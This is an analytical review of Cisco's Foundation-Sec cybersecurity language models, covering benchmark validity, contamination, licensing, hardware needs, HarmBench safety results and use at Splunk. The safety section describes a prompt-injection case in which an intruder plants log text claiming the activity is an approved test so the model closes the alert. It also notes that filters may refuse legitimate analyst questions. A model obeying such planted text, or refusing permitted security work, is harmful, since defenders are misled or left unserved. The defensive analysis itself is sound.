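Most of the ± figures for these tests, unlike those for the security tests, seem to include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. For HumanEval's 164 problems, the formula gives 3.1 points, the same figure that Yang and colleagues report. The last column combines their ± figures, except for MMLU, where it comes from the formula.

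All four of Reasoning's gains over Instruct are well outside the error and all six losses are within it, so the data don't show that Reasoning is worse on any of these tests. The claim of eight is imprecise but broadly right. The gain on AlpacaEval 2 is the largest and the hardest to interpret. Yang and colleagues take it to mean that human evaluators would prefer the model's answers, but GPT-4 Turbo judges this test. Reasoning also beats Llama 3.3 70B by 23 points on it while losing to that model on all nine other general tests, so the judge may be rewarding the style of the answers.

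The tables are more reliable than the text around them. For example, Yang and colleagues write that Reasoning's 79.9% on HumanEval "substantially exceeds" the score of Llama-Primus-Merged, another security model, but that model's score is 81.7% in their table.

### Scores that depend on the answer format

DeepHat-V1-7B, a security model meant for offensive work, did badly in Cisco's later tests because it often put its answer before the last line, and only the last line is scored. Its RCM score fell from 0.664 in Weerawardhena and colleagues' tests to 0.434, and its VSP score fell from 0.808 to 0.045. A VSP score of 0.045 would mean an average error of 9.6 points on a ten-point scale, which hardly any set of real guesses could produce.

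Yang and colleagues explain this in a footnote and add that every other model followed the format, but two scores in their tables cast some doubt on that. Llama-Primus-Nemotron-70B scored 0.239 on VSP, equal to an average error of 7.6 points. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 28% on ATE, while the much smaller GPT-OSS model scored 48%. Neither result seems to measure ability fairly. The leading RCM scores are not odd in this way, so the main finding still holds.

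Instruct's own scores also changed with the set-up. Its SecBench score rose from 68.5% in the first report to 74.4% in the second. On VSP, it did worse than Llama in the first report and better in the second. A likely reason is a change in the prompt for multiple-choice questions, which first required a bare answer and later required one only on the last line, leaving room for some working. It is therefore unsafe to compare scores across the two reports.

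### Could the models have seen the answers?

Contamination is the presence of test questions in training data. Weerawardhena and colleagues audited public training sets for exact copies, shared runs of eight words, and passages with a similar meaning. Searching by meaning produces many false matches because security texts share so much vocabulary. It flagged 28% of CyberMetric-500 in Tülu 3, a public training set, but a language model that checked the matches confirmed only 0.6%. One false match paired a question about comparing strings in a security check with a question about comparison operators in JavaScript.

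Primus-Reasoning contained most of RCM, but the other public datasets contained little of CTIBench. The audit covered other groups' data, not Cisco's. Cisco's base model was trained partly on vulnerability records, and public CVE records often name the CWE. The model may therefore have been trained on many of RCM's answers even if no one copied the test into its training data. The same may be true of GPT-5 and the other large models.

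Yang and colleagues built CWE-Prediction to deal with this. Its 3,000 questions cover 263 types of weakness and come from 2025 CVE entries and GitHub's 2024 and 2025 security advisories. Yang's team calls the data previously unseen, but the dates alone don't show that all of it was. Reasoning's data run to 10 April 2025, so the 2024 advisories and early 2025 CVEs fall before the cutoff. Cisco has not said how many questions come from before that date.

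Some questions may also be too easy. Cisco's sample describes CVE-2025-26949 as "Improper Neutralization of Input During Web Page Generation", which is the official name of the right answer, CWE-79. A model that has learned the CWE catalogue can match the name without analysing the flaw. Questions like this are a fair test of a tool for labelling records but weak evidence of reasoning.

Even so, the results count against the idea that Reasoning merely memorised RCM. If it had, its score should have fallen more than other models' scores on the newer flaws. Its score fell 4.9 points, compared with 7.7 for Llama 3.3 70B and 7.8 for Qwen-3-8B. GPT-5's fell only 2.7, so Reasoning's lead over it disappears. Cisco could largely settle the question by publishing scores for the flaws disclosed after 10 April 2025, with and without the descriptions that name their CWE.

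### Outside results and newer models

All the scores so far come from Cisco. An outside comparison, Wizwand's *Cybersecurity Knowledge Question Answering on MMLU CSec*, covers the base model, not Instruct or Reasoning. On MMLU's computer-security questions, it lists Foundation-Sec-8B at 80 and both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B-Base at 83. With only about 100 questions, a 3-point gap is not meaningful, but the result is consistent with Cisco's finding that security training did not raise scores on general security knowledge. The figures appear to come from the developers of RedSage, a rival family of security models that tops the list. GPT-5 scores 86 in this comparison and 93 in Cisco's tests, another sign that scores depend heavily on the test set-up.

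Anyone can repeat the CTIBench tests, because the questions are public and Cisco has put its testing software, FAITH, on GitHub, but CTI-Reasoning and CWE-Prediction are proprietary. Cisco's descriptions of CTI-Reasoning are also inconsistent. Yang and colleagues say they drew it from CWE and CAPEC, a catalogue of attack patterns, while the model card describes questions about links between ATT&CK entries.

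The comparisons are also old. GPT-5, from August 2025, is among the newest models in Yang and colleagues' tables, and by December 2026 Cisco was testing GPT-6 models. "Best on RCM" was true of the models Cisco tested in January 2026 but may no longer hold. Cisco's model card also limits the claim to systems without retrieval, where the model can't look anything up. A team can let any model search the CWE catalogue, which may shrink a specialist model's advantage.

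### From quiz questions to practical work

When Yang and Karbasi introduced Sec-ACE, Cisco's test for AI agents, they criticised security benchmarks for testing whether a model knows the right answer, when real work requires finding one it doesn't know. That criticism applies to most of the tests Cisco had used for Instruct and Reasoning. Sec-ACE also requires an agent to recover by itself when an approach fails.

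The challenges consist of 850 hacking-competition puzzles, 229 live systems to break into, 37 intrusions to investigate and 178 real vulnerabilities to patch. *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону* (Antipov, 2026) reports the best results among 28 models for each type of challenge. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber solved 78.9% of the puzzles and 86.9% of the break-ins. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.6% on the investigations, and its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 74.7% on the patches.

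The investigations come closest to the daily work of a security operations centre, and skill at attacking did not predict skill at investigating. Yang and Karbasi report that ten models have no results on offensive tasks, mostly because their providers refuse or don't offer such work, and that those ten hold seven of the eight best defence scores. Antipov writes that on questions about hunting for threats in Windows logs, even the best model got only 64.3% right. Small gaps between investigation scores call for caution because all 325 questions come from 37 cases, and a model that misreads one case may get several questions wrong.

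No Foundation-Sec model leads any of the four groups, and Antipov's account of the results doesn't mention any. Readers can check the public leaderboard to see whether Cisco has entered one. The benchmark's testing software supplies the tools and the loop in which an agent works, so a team could also run Instruct 1.1 or Reasoning on the 37 investigations itself. For a buyer who wants a model for a security operations centre, those results would be more informative than a one-point gain on RCM.

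## Licence, safeguards and use in practice

Instruct is a modified copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, and Meta attaches conditions to every copy. Cisco's promise at launch that anyone could download and run Instruct with "no licensing constraints" was therefore inaccurate.

Cisco's Hugging Face card for Instruct doesn't name a licence but refers readers to a file called NOTICE.md, as does the card for Reasoning. In the NOTICE.md for Instruct 1.1, Cisco says Llama 3.1 stays under Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License, while Cisco's changes come under Apache 2.0. This standard open-source licence lets people use, change and sell a work for any purpose if they keep the notices and mark their changes. Instruct and Reasoning come from the same Meta model, so Meta's terms apply to both, though a team should still read the notice that comes with its own download.

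Cisco trained its models by adjusting the eight billion parameters Meta had published, so the two companies' work can't be separated and users have to meet both companies' terms. This also applies to the base model, although FriendliAI's copy of Cisco's model card lists only Apache 2.0. Cisco can license its own changes under Apache 2.0, but it can't waive Meta's terms.

The notice is also unclear about which of Cisco's changes Apache 2.0 covers. Changes "to" the base model could mean the work that produced it or the later chat training. Cisco probably means both, but a company that plans to sell a modified version may want to check with Cisco.

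### What Meta requires

The full licence is in Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, the model's page on Hugging Face. A team that only runs the model internally has few duties beyond obeying the law and Meta's acceptable use policy. Anyone who passes the model on, or offers a product or service that contains it, must also:

- include a copy of the licence;
- display "Built with Llama" prominently on a website, in the interface or in the documentation;
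- keep Meta's copyright line in a notice file;
- put "Llama" at the start of the name of any AI model they build with it and distribute.

The naming rule explains why Instruct's formal name is Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct. It also covers models that developers train on Llama's output. A team that publishes a model trained on examples written by Instruct should assume the rule applies.

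A company needs separate permission if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024. Because the date is fixed, a company that has passed the limit since then seems to be exempt. Customers who receive the model as part of a finished product are also exempt. When it launched Reasoning, Cisco wrote "no commercial agreement required", which is right for almost everyone.

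A company that sues anyone, claiming that Llama 3.1 or its output infringes the company's intellectual property, loses its Llama 3.1 licence on the day it files. Meta can also end the licence of anyone who breaks the terms, and they must then delete the model.

### Why "open-weight" is the better term

Yang and colleagues call Reasoning the first open-source reasoning model for cybersecurity, but Cisco's model card correctly calls it "open-weight". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open source, argues in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that the Llama 3.1 licence breaks two points of that definition by discriminating against some users and restricting what people may use the software for. The licence's user limit is an example of the first problem, and its acceptable use policy is an example of the second.

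An organisation that accepts only recognised open-source licences can't approve these models, and the licence isn't the only problem. According to the European Open Source AI Index, Meta has published code for running Llama 3.1 but not for training it, and Cisco has kept its own training data and code private.

For Llama 3.1, Meta names its Irish subsidiary as the licensor for users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. The Open Source Initiative reports that newer Llama licences exclude European users.

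### Forbidden and discouraged uses

Meta's acceptable use policy is part of the licence, so it is binding. Among other things, it forbids creating malicious code, impairing computer systems, military use, espionage and operating critical infrastructure. The policy lists the ban on malicious code under a heading about breaking the law or violating others' rights, and the ban on operating infrastructure under a heading about risks of death or injury. A tester who attacks a client's system with permission could argue that neither heading applies, and so could a power company that only summarises security alerts. But Meta makes no exception for security work, so both should take legal advice before using the models.

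Cisco's own list of excluded uses, in its model cards, reads as advice rather than as licence terms. Cisco advises against using the models for:

- malware, phishing messages or attack plans against specific organisations;
- security decisions without human review;
- repairing vulnerabilities automatically without testing the repair;
- final rulings on whether a system complies with a security standard;
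- protecting critical infrastructure without expert supervision;
- legal or medical advice.

The first item is hard to reconcile with what Cisco recommends elsewhere. In the same cards, Cisco suggests using the models to write attack plans for red teams, which test an organisation's defences by attacking them. In its launch post for Instruct, Cisco describes internal teams that use the model to "craft custom payloads", meaning the code or input that carries out an attack. The difference is the user's purpose. Cisco warns that the models can't verify who users are or what they intend, so the organisation that runs the model has to control who can use it.

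### Memory and serving software

The memory needed for a model's weights is

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

Eight billion parameters at 16 bits each take 16 GB. The model also needs memory for a cache, which stores intermediate results for every token processed so they don't have to be recomputed. For each token, Llama 3.1 8B stores two sets of 128 numbers in each of 8 attention heads in each of 32 layers, a total of 65,536 numbers, or about 131 kilobytes at 16 bits each. The totals in the table include the weights and a full cache for one conversation.

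| Bits per parameter | Weights alone | Instruct, 4k tokens | Reasoning, 32k tokens | Instruct 1.1, 64k tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 GB | 16.5 GB | 20.3 GB | 24.6 GB |
| 8 | 8 GB | 8.5 GB | 12.3 GB | 16.6 GB |
| 4 | 4 GB | 4.5 GB | 8.3 GB | 12.6 GB |

A 24 GB graphics card can therefore hold Reasoning at 16 bits with a full context window, but not quite Instruct 1.1. Real use takes somewhat more memory than the table shows, and each additional simultaneous conversation needs its own cache.

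In *AI-Powered SOC*, a talk at a Cisco conference, company engineers Maggi and Gioia (2026) say the model can run on a laptop. For shared use, they recommend an AI POD, a bundle of servers, networking and software that Cisco sells. They call retrieval from a database "expensive, and difficult" because it needs its own hosting. But Cisco recommends retrieval in its model cards, so a buyer should budget for it.

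Splunk, Cisco's log-analysis subsidiary, recommends considering quantization, which stores parameters in fewer bits, for smaller devices and constrained cloud environments. Quantization rounds the parameters, which can make a model less accurate. Cisco offers an 8-bit version of the base model, *Foundation-Sec-8B-Q8_0-GGUF*, and a community page, *Foundation-Sec-8B GGUF*, has versions down to about three bits. The community page's tests used Meta's Llama 3 8B chat model, not Cisco's, and Cisco's score tables for Instruct and Reasoning don't include quantized versions. A team that wants a 4-bit model should first compare it with the 16-bit one on a few hundred of its own cases.

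Cisco provides a command for running the models in production with vLLM, an open-source program that serves language models to other software. SGLang is an alternative, and llama.cpp is the usual choice for running compressed models on ordinary computers. All three accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a tool written for OpenAI's models may need little more than a new server address.

The vLLM command for Reasoning includes an option that selects a parser to separate the reasoning trace from the answer. Without it, a program designed to read only a CWE number may receive the whole trace. The command also includes "trust-remote-code", which allows the server to run Python code that comes with the downloaded model. vLLM supports Llama models without such code, so a security team can leave this option out.

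### How the models handle harmful requests

Cisco tested safety with HarmBench, a set of 400 requests for help with harms such as malware, fraud, harassment and violence. A model passes when it refuses or responds safely. Weerawardhena and colleagues ran the test for Instruct in 2025, and Yang and colleagues ran it again in 2026.

| Set-up | Passed, 2025 | Passed, 2026 | Failures in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
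| Llama 3.1 8B chat model | 72.43% | 62.75% | 149 |
| Instruct | 91.98% | 95.00% | 20 |
| Instruct with Llama Guard | 99.25% | – | – |
| Reasoning, no system prompt | – | 54.25% | 183 |
| Reasoning, with system prompt | – | 93.00% | 28 |
| Reasoning, with system prompt and Llama Guard | – | 98.25% | 7 |

Llama's score fell by almost ten points between the two tests, while Instruct's rose by three. Both names refer to the same versions as before, so Llama's score probably fell because the test conditions changed, such as the system prompt, the sampling settings or the way Cisco judged the responses. The number of requests may also have changed, since the 2025 percentages correspond exactly to 289, 367 and 396 passes out of 399, and a single run of 400 could not produce the first two.

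Figures from different tests therefore can't show which model is safer. In the 2026 test, which included both, Instruct was ahead by eight requests, a gap small enough to be chance. Comparing Reasoning's 93% with Instruct's original 92% would instead suggest that Reasoning was slightly better.

### What the system prompt does

Adding a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message, cut the Reasoning model's failures from 183 to 28. Without one, the model did worse than Meta's chat model.

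Instruct's 32-point lead over Llama might be due entirely to its system prompt. Yang and colleagues tested Instruct with its default system prompt but mention none for Llama, and a prompt raised Reasoning's score by 39 points. To find out, Cisco would have to test both models with the same prompt and with none.

Cisco's Hugging Face card for Reasoning omits the 54.25% figure. It lists the 93% figure without mentioning a system prompt and describes the model's safety as reasonable "out-of-the-box". The launch post gives only the 98.25% figure. Buyers who read only these two pages would not learn how much the model's safety depends on a system prompt that they can delete.

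Weerawardhena and colleagues built Instruct's system prompt into its chat template, the code that formats a conversation for the model, but an operator can change or override the prompt. A team using Reasoning should check which instructions the model receives. Cisco's sample code sends only a user message, but it prepares the formatted conversation as plain text, which a developer can print and read. An appendix to Yang and colleagues' report includes the prompt they tested.

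Both technical reports state that the models had no dedicated safety training beyond basic instruction-tuning, though the supervised fine-tuning data for Reasoning included roughly 180,000 safety examples (8.9% of the total). The reinforcement learning that followed had no safety category. Cisco has not published a HarmBench score from between the two stages, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning weakened the safety behaviour learned in fine-tuning.

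### What Llama Guard adds, and what HarmBench leaves out

Llama Guard is a separate model from Meta that checks both the user's request and the answer against a list of harmful categories and blocks what it flags. Adding it reduced the number of requests that Reasoning failed on from 28 to 7. Cisco recommends such a filter for both models. The version used in the test, Llama-Guard-3-8B, also has eight billion parameters, so it needs about another 16 GB of memory at 16 bits and adds computation to every exchange.

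A filter can also block legitimate work. Security analysts have to ask how malware works or why a phishing message fooled someone, and Weerawardhena and colleagues complain that strict safeguards limit the use of commercial models in security. Cisco's test doesn't measure this problem. All its requests are harmful, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Weerawardhena's and Yang's teams report how often their models resist harmful requests, but not how often the models or the filter refuse legitimate ones. A security team can measure this by running a sample of its analysts' past questions through the full set-up.

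For a security operations centre, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read, may be a greater danger than harmful requests. An intruder who controls part of a log line could write that the activity is an approved test and that the alert should be closed. The analyst's request is harmless, so a high HarmBench score is little evidence that the model would ignore the hidden text. Weerawardhena and colleagues state that they did not train Instruct to resist prompt injection or jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. Cisco's advice to limit what the model can do and have people review its output is better protection here. If the model can only suggest closing an alert, an analyst still has a chance to catch the mistake.

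These safeguards are for organisations that want to keep their own users and systems within limits. They do not stop a person who downloads a model to misuse it, because that person can remove the system prompt, leave out Llama Guard and train the model further.

### Use inside Cisco and Splunk

In Cisco's April 2025 announcement of the base model, the engineer Omar Santos said the company was exploring how to embed it across its internal security tools. By August, Cisco reported pilots of Instruct with its incident-response team, CSIRT, and in Cisco XDR, a product that combines alerts from different security tools. The model sorted alerts, matched evidence to ATT&CK tactics, reconstructed timelines and drafted reports. Cisco wrote that this reduced false positives and sped up triage but gave no figures. It also mentioned early deployments in three groups that work on product and web security,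 including one at Meraki, its cloud-networking business.

In January 2026, Yang and colleagues thanked CSIRT for helping with the model's real-world "adoption". Soon afterwards, Maggi and Gioia still described the work at Splunk, CSIRT and XDR as pilots. They demonstrated an XDR workflow in which an analyst opens an incident and sends its contents to Instruct on an AI POD. This shows that a customer could build such a link, but not that XDR includes one.

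The evidence of use at Splunk is stronger. In a talk announced for 26 February, Splunk (2026) listed Instruct 1.1 among the models running inside Splunk Cloud Platform, its hosted service. Splunk has since said that its hosted models are generally available to that service's customers. On its Splunk AI Toolkit page, it recommends Foundation-Sec for security and OpenAI's GPT-OSS for general reasoning.

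Cisco also documents an AI assistant that can summarise incidents in Splunk Enterprise Security, which analysts use to investigate alerts. If the customer selects the Splunk-hosted model, the assistant sends these requests to Instruct 1.1, which returns an overview, a timeline, the matching ATT&CK techniques and suggested next steps. So Instruct 1.1 has moved beyond pilots, at least for summaries. Cisco and Splunk name no such feature for Reasoning in these announcements.

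Customers who use the model through Splunk instead of running it locally need no graphics processor, but their data is in Splunk's cloud. This changes little for organisations that already keep their logs there, but makes the option unsuitable for air-gapped networks.

### Use outside Cisco

Hugging Face showed 11,134 downloads of Instruct over the previous month in late July 2026, and 8,197 of Reasoning in late August. Both models still attract interest months after release, but the figures don't show how many organisations use them, because Hugging Face counts requests for files. An automated test that fetches the model every night can add thirty downloads a month, while a company that downloads it once and copies it to a hundred servers adds one. The count also leaves out downloads from other pages, including those for the compressed versions, and customers who use the model through Splunk.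 Since the two figures cover different months, they don't reliably show which model is more popular.

The compressed versions are better evidence of practical interest, because someone worked to make the base model run on smaller machines. Researchers have also used the base model for comparison, as in results that appear to come from RedSage's developers. Neither use shows that a security team outside Cisco depends on one of these models daily. A buyer who wants evidence of that should ask Cisco for a reference customer, and ask that customer which model it runs, on what tasks, and how often analysts have to correct the output.
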